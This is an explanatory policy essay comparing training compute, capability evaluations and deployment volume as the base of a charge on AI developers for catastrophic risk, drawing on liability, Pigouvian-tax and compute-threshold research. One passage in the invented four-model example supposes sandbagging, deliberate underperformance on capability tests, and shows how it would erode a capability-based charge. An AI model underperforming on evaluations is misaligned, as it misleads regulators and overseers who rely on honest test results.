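# Training compute, capability or deployment volume as the base of an AI catastrophe-risk charge

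## What a risk charge is and what its base does

A risk charge is a compulsory payment by an AI developer, meant to reflect the expected catastrophic harm that the developer's activity imposes on other people. Its proponents call it a tax, an insurance premium or an indemnity fee, and would apply it to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Some writers use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction. New York's law on frontier models, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

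The base of a risk charge is the measured quantity from which a government calculates the bill, as litres are for a fuel tax. The three serious candidates are the computation used to train a model, the capabilities that testers find in it, and the volume of its use.

### Why a developer may take too little care

When OpenAI sells a product, the product may harm someone who had no part in the sale. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro, explains the problem this way in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Economists call this kind of cost a negative externality. The product's price doesn't include it, so neither buyer nor seller has a financial reason to consider it.

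Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them is an expected harm of $80 billion. Leaving aside what customers gain and what future generations lose, the bet is bad for the world. It is still very attractive to the company, because its owners' own deaths are a tiny part of the total harm.

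The usual remedy for harm to others is a lawsuit, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. This works only while the damage is smaller than what the developer can pay. Beyond that point the firm is what lawyers call judgment-proof: it goes bankrupt and the rest of the damage goes uncompensated. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of a system with a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected external harm, probability times cost, is $2 billion. Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion. It can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $200 million. A safeguard that costs $300 million and halves the chance of disaster would remove $1 billion of expected harm but only $100 million of the firm's expected loss, so a firm that considers only its own finances won't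 buy it.

Liability insurance raises the limit but doesn't remove it. In the AXRP interview, Weil says policies are usually capped at around $10 billion, which covers about a thousand deaths at $10 million per life.

Poor incentives may not be the only problem. Some developers may simply think the risk is small, and Weil accepts that liability alone would do less to change their conduct. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, suspects that leading developers normally think this way. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because the others hold back. Requiring payment in advance has an advantage here, because a firm that believes a catastrophe is impossible can ignore the prospect of a lawsuit but still has to pay the charge.

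### Putting a price on the harm

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea of correcting an externality with a tax to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as an example in 1920. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Suppose that burning a litre of petrol does 20 cents of harm to people other than the driver, and the government adds a tax of 20 cents to the price. Drivers who value a trip at more than its full price still make it, while the rest walk or stay at home, and no official has to judge which trips are worth making.

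A fuel tax works well for carbon dioxide because a litre emits about the same amount whoever burns it. It is a poor way to charge for the risk of car crashes, since drunk drivers pay the same per litre as careful ones. Weil, who once advocated carbon taxes, thinks AI risk is more like crash risk. Two models of the same size can carry very different risks if one company has done far more to make its model safe, yet both companies would pay the same tax if it were based on size. Weil would therefore rely on courts. If an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the jury would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

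That plan has gaps, some of which Weil concedes. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the plan does little if no near miss comes before the disaster. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts' estimates would vary wildly, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. Weil's plan also still depends on measurement, because it includes compulsory liability insurance in amounts that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Part of the objection remains serious. If nobody can judge a system's risk well until it has failed at something, then every base will track risk loosely, and a government can only look for the least bad one.

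### Trout's indemnity programme

Trout proposes making the government the insurer. Under the AI Disaster Insurance Program, any developer that trains a model above a set level of effective compute would have to buy an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its liabilities. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given number of operations yields. A government agency would estimate this factor, which is difficult.

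The developer would pay a fee for each training run. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probabilities in a survey. Both sets of estimates would determine a scale of fees, which Trout recommends making a function of effective compute. The scale would apply until the next survey, perhaps a year later. The revenue would fund safety research, adding to whatever developers contributed to each project.

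Compensation is almost a side issue in this design. Trout points out that governments are also judgment-proof in an existential catastrophe. No indemnity would be paid afterwards, so the fee can help only by changing what developers do beforehand. The paper describes the programme as, from another angle, a Pigouvian tax.

### Base, rate, threshold and payer

The base, rate, threshold and payer of a risk charge are separate decisions, though arguments about risk charges often conflate them. A hypothetical statute might require a developer to pay $1 million for every 10^25 operations used to train a model, provided that the total exceeds 10^26. The base is the number of operations, the rate is $1 million per 10^25 operations, and the threshold is 10^26 operations, below which the developer owes nothing. The payer is the developer, though the statute could instead charge the cloud company that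 rents out the chips, or the customer. The developer would owe $50 million for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and nothing for one trained with 9 × 10^25.

Base and threshold are the easiest terms to confuse. New York's RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both numbers are thresholds, because they aren't used to calculate an amount owed, and a developer at ten times the threshold has the same duties as one just past it. A threshold only has to sort firms into two groups, so errors matter mainly near the line, whereas a base has to be roughly right over its whole range. Compute might therefore be a good way to identify frontier developers but a poor way to calculate what they owe. Trout uses effective compute as both threshold and base.

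Trout would charge the developer because it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially as models act with less supervision and customers know less about them than developers do. The developer may then pass the charge on to customers by raising its prices. Faivre and Cen don't see this as a failure, because higher prices reduce demand for whatever causes the harm.

The rate of a Pigouvian tax should match the harm done by one more unit of the base, but a well-chosen rate can't make up for a badly chosen base. Trout complains that the United States government charged each nuclear plant an indemnity fee equal to its maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. Under such a fee, two 1,000-megawatt plants would receive the same bill even if one operator replaced worn valves early and drilled its staff twice as often as the other. Doubling the multiplier would double both bills and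 still give neither operator any reason to replace a valve. The only precaution the fee could reward was building a smaller plant, a choice the operator made once, at the design stage.

Under any charge, a precaution saves the firm the rate times the amount by which it lowers the base. A precaution that leaves the base unchanged therefore saves the firm nothing, however high the rate.

This is a problem for Trout's programme because effective compute seems much like maximum power output. It also measures size, and a developer largely settles it when planning the run. The programme partly addresses this because experts would revise their estimates at every survey. If the whole industry learned to train safer models at a given level of compute, fees would fall, but they would fall for every firm, including those that had done nothing. Trout does mention an individualised fee, but the sample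 survey question covers only the chance of disaster from "an AI trained on compute x". Asking experts about each developer's models by name would reward individual care, but it would also replace compute with something closer to the experts' opinion of the developer.

### The three candidates

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer must secure chips and electricity in advance, so it has a good estimate of the total before training begins. The rule still has to define which operations count. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress from the office of Rep. Trahan, counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. If only the original run counted, a developer could lower its total by moving work to later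 stages.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The tests that matter for a risk charge look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human help. Results come after training, or at best from partly trained versions along the way. A charge on this base could rise with the number or level of dangerous abilities found. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests a similar scheme in which a regulator would judge the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only with matching insurance.

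Deployment volume is how much people and programs use a model. The authority could measure it in tokens (the short words or pieces of words by which companies meter use), users, revenue, or computing time spent running the model. Nobody knows the figure until after release, and it grows month by month. It also depends on what the authority counts as use. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on tokens sold would miss training. It would also miss internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. New York's legislators evidently regard internal use as a possible source of catastrophe, since the RAISE Act requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of that risk.

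The list leaves out profit, although Faivre and Cen suggest taxing excess profits as one response to the dangers of large models. They acknowledge that such taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. Like the nuclear fee, the tax could stay the same even if a company doubled its precautions.

Each base can be judged by three tests. The first is how well it tracks expected external harm across developers and as technology changes. The second is how cheaply and reliably an outsider can measure it. The third is how easily a developer can avoid the charge. A base that nobody can reduce is useless, and Faivre and Cen require that the payer be able to reduce the quantity. Avoidance becomes a problem when a developer can reduce the quantity without reducing the danger.

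The last test is when the figure becomes known. A late figure can still influence a developer's early decisions if the developer can predict it. But the authority has to collect before the disaster, and some disasters could happen without a release, because thieves might copy the model or it might do damage while in use inside the company. Faivre and Cen would put the price close to the customer where harm grows with use, and close to production where the harm starts there and is hard to reverse. Catastrophic risk from AI plausibly includes both kinds of harm, which is one reason no candidate does best on every test.

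### Charges now in force

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have levied a charge on AI developers for catastrophic risk, though the evidence is mostly American. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers local, state and federal options in the United States, from a fee on data-centre water to a wealth tax, and none of the 34 is a charge for catastrophic risk.

Legislators have nonetheless proposed or approved taxes on some of these bases for other purposes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill, in the news in September, that would put an excise tax on AI tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. The tax would fall on deployment volume, but it is meant to address job loss. Virginia's legislators have approved what Faivre and Cen believe to be the first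 American tax tied directly to the electricity use of data centres. Electricity use follows computation fairly closely, though the tax also covers every other kind of computing in the building.

New York comes nearest to a risk charge. The bill that amended the RAISE Act would have large frontier developers pay assessments to cover administrative costs, according to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50 that predates the governor's signature in March 2026. A risk charge would apply to the same developers, but the amount of these assessments depends on what the state spends on administration. If the state spent $10 million a year, developers would owe $10 million between them, however dangerous their models were.

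## How much of the benefit is lost when the base does not match the harm

A charge on compute, capability or deployment can match what a developer pays to the expected harm it imposes on others only to the extent that the base rises and falls with that harm. Each base tracks a different part of it.

### The factors of expected harm

Risk analysts usually write expected harm as a product. For each route by which AI could help an attacker, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it would do if it did. They subtract the harm attackers would have done without AI, then add up the results for all routes.

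To compare bases, it helps to divide the product differently. The expected external harm from a model is roughly the chance that it has a dangerous capability, times the number of opportunities for that capability to cause harm, times the chance that the safeguards fail on each occasion, times the severity of the harm when they do. Take some invented numbers. There is a 50% chance that a model can give real help to someone building a weapon, 200 people a year try to get that help, the safeguards fail once in a thousand attempts, and each failure costs $10 billion. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year. (Multiplying averages like this treats the factors as independent, which is generous, since attackers will prefer whichever model has the weakest safeguards.)

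The harm from one more unit of any factor depends on all the other factors. In this example, one more would-be attacker adds $5 million of expected harm, but would add nothing if the model were certain to be useless for weapons. The right rate on opportunities is therefore the product of the other three factors, which differs between developers. A single rate per token, set for the average model, overcharges a harmless translation system and undercharges a dangerous model.

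Capability evaluations give some evidence of whether the dangerous ability exists and, to some extent, how severe the harm could be. Deployment volume is a proxy for opportunities to cause a catastrophe, though very little ordinary use provides one. Training compute is less direct than capability evaluations because it only helps to predict capability. None of the three measures safeguards. If the developer in the example halves the rate at which its safeguards fail, it removes $500 million of expected harm a year, but its charge stays the same because its compute, capability score and sales have not changed.

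A charge on one factor might still be good enough if that factor accounted for most of the danger, but the best evidence, which concerns cyberattacks, shows no sign of such a factor. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. They asked nine security experts how AI would change each factor in one of the models, and used language models as simulated experts for all nine. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase in risk, and none of them played the key role. The authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and cybercrime may be a poor guide to catastrophe.

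### Activity and care

Economists who study accidents distinguish between activity level and care level. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the example of driving, where activity is how many miles a person drives and care is how cautiously they drive each mile. An AI developer's activity includes training bigger models and selling more tokens, while its care includes guarding the model against theft, watching for misuse and training it to refuse dangerous requests.

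Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, analyzes a tax that depends on activity alone. Suppose that oil tankers differ in expected harm per barrel and that the government can't tell them apart. The best tax per barrel equals the average harm. Operators of safe tankers then ship too little oil, and operators of dangerous ones ship too much.

Suppose instead that all operators are alike, but each can pay for precautions such as crew training, a pilot boat or sonar. The tax per barrel is the same with or without them, so nobody buys any. The operators ship the right amount of oil given how dangerous their tankers are, but the tankers are much more dangerous than they need to be.

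That last result is stark because Shavell's operators have no other reason to be careful. AI developers do have other reasons, because they could lose customers, their reputation or their own lives, and could be sued for as much as they can pay. A charge on activity does not add to those reasons.

Capability is a partial exception. A developer that removes dangerous material from the training data, so that its model never learns to help with pathogens, may score lower and pay less. But the charge would not reward safeguards on a dangerous ability the model already has. A deployment charge has a weaker version of the same effect. A developer that turns away suspicious customers pays slightly less, but it would save just as much by turning away the same number of harmless ones.

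To reward care in general, the authority has to adjust the rate. It might take 30% off the bill of a developer whose safeguards withstand an attack by outside testers. Trout lists the tools insurers use for this purpose, including individually priced premiums, monitoring, and cover that requires certain practices. Faivre and Cen mention credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks. All of these require somebody to inspect the precautions, and Shavell leaves precautions out of the tax because they may be costly to verify, or because firms may choose them after the government has set the tax. A care discount requires much of the case-by-case judgment that a simple base would avoid.

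Shavell proposes using liability in full, with a tax to make up for the cases in which victims never sue. This works less well for catastrophes because liability is weakest where a developer is judgment-proof, a problem that Shavell's model sets aside. The charge would then have to provide most of the incentive for care in the cases where care is most needed.

### The R-squared result

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under certain conditions, R-squared equals the share of the attainable welfare gain that a tax secures when its base does not perfectly match the harm. R-squared is calculated here by plotting the true harm from each product against the quantity that the government taxes and fitting a straight line. It is the share of the variation in harm that the best-fitting line accounts for, ranging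 from 0 if the line predicts no better than the average to 1 if every product lies on the line.

If a government overcharges for a product, people buy too little of it, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the error. The average loss on each missing purchase is half the error, so it grows in proportion too. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the error, so a charge that is wrong by $50 causes 25 times the loss of one that is wrong by $10. Undercharging causes the same kind of loss because people buy too much. Across all products, the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared errors. An ordinary regression line minimizes this sum, so it is also the best tax schedule the government can build on that base.

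"Attainable gain" here means the gain from replacing a flat tax with a perfect one. The flat tax, which is the baseline in the working-paper version of Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), is the same on every product and set at the average harm. An R-squared of 0.3 therefore means that a tax achieves 30% of that gain, not 30% of the possible gain over having no tax. In their results, fuel-economy rules that ignore how far different cars travel in their lifetimes have an R-squared of 0.29, whereas replacing a good laboratory test of fuel economy with a noisier one still gives an R-squared above 0.97.

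The conditions are demanding: the harm from a unit of each product must stay the same whatever the tax, and demand must change linearly with price. The errors in the tax must be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond, and close substitutes must not tend to have similar errors. The model also leaves out new technology and the entry and exit of products, and treats the taxed attribute as fixed, so firms don't redesign products to lower their tax.

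Frontier AI breaks most of these conditions. If harm per unit is fixed, nobody becomes more careful, so R-squared measures only how well a charge steers which models developers build and how much of each. It leaves out any loss of care. Developers also choose how much compute to use, and they will choose differently once the charge depends on it. A handful of firms deciding whether to begin a billion-dollar training run do not produce a smooth demand curve. The statistic is useful for thinking about bases, but it isn't a reliable estimate for this industry.

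The regression also requires data on true harms, which do not exist. Jacobsen and colleagues show that random error in the harm figures makes R-squared too low, which an analyst can correct for. Using expert guesses about AI could instead make it too high. Trout's proposed survey describes a model only by its compute, so anyone who regressed the typical answers on compute would probably find an excellent fit.

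### Four invented models

An invented example illustrates the result. Compute is in units of 10^25 operations, capability is a score out of ten, deployment is an index of use, and expected harm is in millions of dollars a year. The last three columns give the bill in millions of dollars under the best-fitting line for each base.

| Model | Compute | Capability | Deployment | Expected harm | Compute bill | Capability bill | Deployment bill |
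|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold frontier model | 50 | 9 | 100 | 100 | 72 | 84 | 75 |
| Efficient follower | 5 | 8 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 71 | 67 |
| Large but weak model | 40 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 66 | 9 | 63 |
| Frontier model kept in-house | 60 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 78 | 96 | 55 |

R-squared is about 0.12 for compute, 0.91 for capability and 0.04 for deployment. If the charge is based on compute, the developer of the large but weak model pays $66 million for $10 million of harm, while the follower pays $45 million for $60 million of harm. If it is based on deployment, the bills hardly differ from a flat charge of $65 million each, because one of the two most dangerous models has the most use and the other has none.

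The baseline makes a large difference. If the models don't compete for customers and all four developers respond equally to a dollar of charge, the flat charge alone achieves 78% of the possible gain over no charge. The compute line raises this to 80% and the capability line to 98%. An R-squared of 0.12 is therefore less of a problem than it sounds, provided that the authority gets the average harm right. But the average harm from frontier models may be the hardest number to estimate, and a flat charge gives developers no reason to take care.

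These bills also include a fixed part, so with deployment as the base, the developer of a model that nobody outside the company uses still owes $55 million. If the authority charged only a rate times the base, as most proposals imply, that developer would pay nothing. Even with the best possible rate for each base, the sum of squared errors would be about 8,900 for deployment and 5,900 for compute, both worse in this example than the 4,900 from billing everyone the same amount. Capability would still do far better, at about 800.

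Substitution could change the figures too. The compute charge undercharges both the sold frontier model and the follower. If customers mostly switch between those two, a more accurate charge would produce a smaller gain by treating them differently, and the compute charge would achieve more than 0.12 of that gain.

The advantage of capability as a base depends on honest scores. If sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on the tests, lowers the follower's score from 8 to 4 and the in-house model's from 10 to 5, R-squared falls to 0.64. That figure overstates how well the base would work, because it assumes that the authority knows the true harms and redraws the line to fit the false scores. Redrawing it would also raise the charge on the sold frontier model, whose developer reported honestly, from $84 million to $111 million. If the authority didn't notice the sandbagging and kept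 the old line, the charge would be $22 million for the follower and $34 million for the in-house model. The squared errors would then add up to almost exactly the same total as under a flat charge, so the capability base would lose its advantage.

The ranking of the three bases follows from the assumed numbers and is not evidence about real models. Leaving out the in-house model raises deployment from 0.04 to 0.94, slightly ahead of capability at 0.91. Leaving out the follower instead raises compute from 0.12 to 0.66. The case against deployment therefore depends on how much danger comes from models that developers use only in-house, and the case against compute depends largely on how little compute followers need to match the frontier.

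### Whether the first developer adds the most risk

The analysis so far has assumed that the harm from each model doesn't depend on what other developers do. This may be wrong for AI. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the damage of one, but the first model that can design a pathogen may raise the world's risk a great deal, while the fifth adds little because anyone who wanted such help could already get it. If so, harm isn't proportional to compute, capability or deployment, and charging later developers the same as the first overcharges them. The authority might do better to charge for how far a model exceeds the best one already available.

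This is a good objection to any constant rate. Anterola and colleagues measure harm against a baseline, so a follower's added harm depends on whether that baseline already includes the leader's model. They note that OpenAI also takes other developers' behaviour into account, and calls this marginal risk. The objection also undermines the R-squared result, which requires each product's harm to stay fixed, because a charge that stopped the leader would change the harm done by everyone behind it.

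Followers should not necessarily pay little, because they often widen access. The leader may sell a model only to vetted customers, and a follower may then publish its own model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure figure that depends on the kind of release. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less. Open weights can count as more than 1, because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety features and build it into automated tools.

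If the leader's restricted release counts as 0.2 and the follower's open release as 2, the follower adds nine times as much exposure as the leader did. These figures are illustrative, as are the paper's own exposure figures. The leader could also withdraw its model after a near miss, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Exempting followers would therefore make it cheapest to come second with weak safeguards. There is a better case for charging everyone and adding a surcharge for whoever advances the frontier. Even then, the authority couldn't neatly divide the harm between leader and follower. A follower may have trained its model on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation, so some of the follower's harm would not have been possible without the leader.

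### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

The other objection is to taxes themselves. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Pigouvian taxes miss the best outcome when developers hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. Their mathematical model has one developer, many households and two periods. Households buy licences to use an algorithm, and the harm to everyone grows with the number of licences. At the start nobody knows how harmful the algorithm is, but the developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as society is. Selling a limited number of licences in the first period tests the algorithm, and selling more makes the test more likely to reveal the risk. In the second period the developer releases the algorithm to everybody or withdraws it.

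If the developer and society agreed about the risk, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurred would lead the developer to test and release as society would want. But a developer that is more optimistic than society expects to pay less tax and releases too readily. If it believes there will be no harm, the tax has no effect on its decisions.

A tax set in advance at the regulator's own estimate removes most of this problem, since the developer must pay it regardless of what the developer believes. A small error remains in the second-period release decision because the developer would suffer from the harm like any household and still underestimates its own share. The error is small because that share is only one household's part of the total harm.

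The serious error is in testing. An optimistic developer expects good results and large later profits, so it overvalues the test and sells too many test licences. In one version of the model, with the parameter for how quickly tests yield information set at one half, a developer that expects twice the later gain the regulator does will run a test four times as large, up to the size that guarantees an answer. The regulator could correct for this only by tailoring the tax to each developer's beliefs, but a developer that knew this would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to pay less.

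Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy instead. The regulator first either approves the algorithm for full release or requires a test with a maximum number of licences. After seeing the test results, it permits release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator doesn't need to know what anyone believes. Every developer in the model wants to test at least as widely as society would like, so they all test up to the limit. The policy reaches the best outcome, even when limited liability prevents the regulator from taxing a firm more than its revenue.

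The model is narrow, which limits how far it damages the case for a risk charge.

The paper compares its policy with a tax proportional to the number of licences. It notes that a tax with a sudden jump, which confiscates the revenue of a developer that departs from the efficient number, would achieve the same result as the policy, but such a tax is effectively a limit enforced with money. The model also uses society's beliefs as the correct standard. If the regulator is too pessimistic, its limit will be wrong for the same reason that its tax would be.

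The developer in the model can't make its algorithm any safer, so the result doesn't apply to how much care developers take. It does support charging in advance rather than after the harm, and it is a good reason to add an approval step when a developer decides how widely to try out a system that nobody yet understands.

Harm in this model comes only from licences, and it stops when the developer withdraws the algorithm. This reasonably describes a product that spreads misinformation, but it leaves out disasters that happen without a release. A limit on test licences would come too late for those, so the regulator would have to act on something earlier, such as the training run or the first internal use.

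## Training compute as the base

A training run is one of the few things a government can charge for before a model exists. Before it can bill for the run, the government has to decide how to count the computing operations used.

### Two ways of counting

One method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, applies this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is 3.8 × 10^25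 operations. A more detailed calculation, which allows for very long documents in the training data, differs by about 6%.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. That assumes full speed, but real training runs usually reach 20% to 60% of it because chips wait for data and for one another. Meta used 16,384 of the newer H100 chips, which peak at about 10^15 operations per second. Assuming they ran for 70 days at 40% utilisation, they performed 16,384 × 10^15 × 6.05 million seconds × 0.4, or about 4.0 × 10^25 operations.

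The two methods don't always agree so well. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4, and they cite earlier work that puts the usual maximum at 2. A factor of 1.4 hardly matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it would turn a $50 million charge into a $70 million one. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean. The Commission's guidance accepts either method, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. If a tax authority did the same, developers would soon use whichever method gave the lower figure.

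Operations also differ in precision. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of precision roughly doubles their speed. A model trained with 16-bit operations is about as capable as one trained with the same number of 32-bit operations, so a charge per operation doesn't need to adjust for the difference. More radical designs are a problem for such a charge. BitNet, for example, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues estimate from its energy use that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. A developer using BitNet would then owe 97% less for a model with the same number of parameters, trained on the same number of tokens.

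### What the total includes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and the attempts may take far more computing than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training anything else.

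By the same reasoning, they leave out the computing used to generate synthetic data (text written by other models) when the data could train any model. The Commission's guidelines include it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Including it has drawbacks, even if it sounds safer, because a developer may generate many samples to keep one, and a dataset from outside comes with no record of the computing used to make it.

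Erben and colleagues also leave out failed runs and abandoned experiments, since these don't change the final model's parameters. This makes sense for predicting what the final model can do, but less sense for a risk charge, because thieves can steal an abandoned model too. Trout's fee would presumably cover runs that later failed, since a developer would pay it before each run.

Expert advice on whether to count fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, changed within a year. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage on general text, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total and many downstream firms would have had to measure it again for each version. But in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that had used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues,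 who now include Heim, count every operation that contributes directly to the final parameters. They would excuse developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. That exemption is acceptable in a filter, but under a charge developers would try to fit as much compute as they could within it.

A charge on training compute also needs a rule for combined models. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component because, they argue, combining models adds little new ability, though they admit that developers could hide operations by combining models. At $1 million per 10^25 operations, a developer that joined ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, would owe $1 million under their rule and $10 million if the authority counted all ten.

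### Heim and Koessler's case

Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models a regulator should look at. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The total is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. It is hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute without changing its algorithm gets a weaker model. It also rises with the developer's means. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, which no small laboratory can afford.

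They defend compute only as an "initial filter", after which evaluations should determine what a developer must do. Compute loosely predicts a model's error in predicting text, which loosely predicts capability, which loosely predicts risk, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Their general rule is that duties based on cruder measures should be cheaper to meet and more provisional. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, whereas rules on how developers may deploy them need careful cost-benefit analysis. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well.

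A large, non-refundable charge is close to the worst use of compute under Heim and Koessler's rule. If compute is used as a filter, the developer of a harmless model that gets flagged fills in some forms and evaluations clear the model, whereas the same developer would lose $50 million to a charge.

Some of the case for using compute carries over to a charge. Compute is just as easy to count and to know in advance when money depends on it. It also rises with the developer's means, which is a reason to think the developer can pay but doesn't show how much harm the developer does.

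The correlation between training compute and capability carries over least well to a charge, because the base of a charge should also rise in proportion to harm. Researchers generally find that each tenfold increase in compute brings a broadly similar step in performance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) accordingly suggests approximating capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. A charge proportional to training compute rises tenfold with each step, which is correct only if harm does too, and nobody has shown that it does. If harm rises more slowly, a charge set correctly for mid-sized models will be too high for the largest.

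The number of payers would also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 with more than 10^25. Billing the developers of 81 models would be less work than evaluating the models, because the bills are simple to calculate.

### Hooker's criticism and the recent evidence

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute is even a good filter. She points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. She attributes much of the recent progress to cleaner data, better training methods, and techniques that use extra compute when the model runs. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations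 over some other number.

Her examples slightly understate the case for compute because they compare parameter counts, and a small model trained on much more text can close most of the gap in operations with a larger one. The examples also compare newer models with older ones, which shows that methods improve but not that extra compute has stopped helping a developer who uses today's methods.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the thresholds' purpose. They argue that a filter can acceptably miss some dangerous models if other rules catch them, and they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Erben and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission apply its stricter duties to a smaller model on other grounds. These are good defenses of compute as a filter, but they don't support it as the base of a charge, which has no second mechanism to recover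 the money when a developer is undercharged for an efficient model.

Evidence since then mostly favours Hooker. Erben and colleagues show, across 231 language models, that those trained with more compute still make fewer errors in predicting text. But they also report that compute correlates only weakly with average scores across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. In one study they cite, a 1.3-billion-parameter model improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Small models improved in this way still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones. For a risk charge, the unreliability on single tasks is more worrying than the weak correlation with average scores, because helping someone make a pathogen is closer to a single task than to an average.

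*Beyond Training* (2026) calls the claim that "training compute determines capability" "empirically false at the frontier". The paper relies on existing research and offers no new measurement of how far the correlation has fallen. It still describes compute thresholds as useful for a first screening. To serve as the base of a charge, compute needs only to correlate closely enough with capability among the models that developers are training in a given year. There seems to be no good estimate of that correlation for 2026. It is probably weaker than when legislators chose their thresholds, but by an unknown amount.

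### Lowering the bill without lowering the danger

Under the hypothetical statute that charges $1 million per 10^25 operations and nothing on totals up to 10^26, a developer has several ways to pay less for much the same model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute some of these save and suggests how the law should respond.

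Distillation and similar reuse of an existing model can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for this saving when they count compute. An authority might, for example, treat a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations as if it had used 2 × 10^26, so that the developer owed $20 million instead of nothing. But a developer that had saved only a factor of three would then pay more than three times what it should. The authority also has to know that distillation took place, and Erben and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains text from another model, let alone which one.

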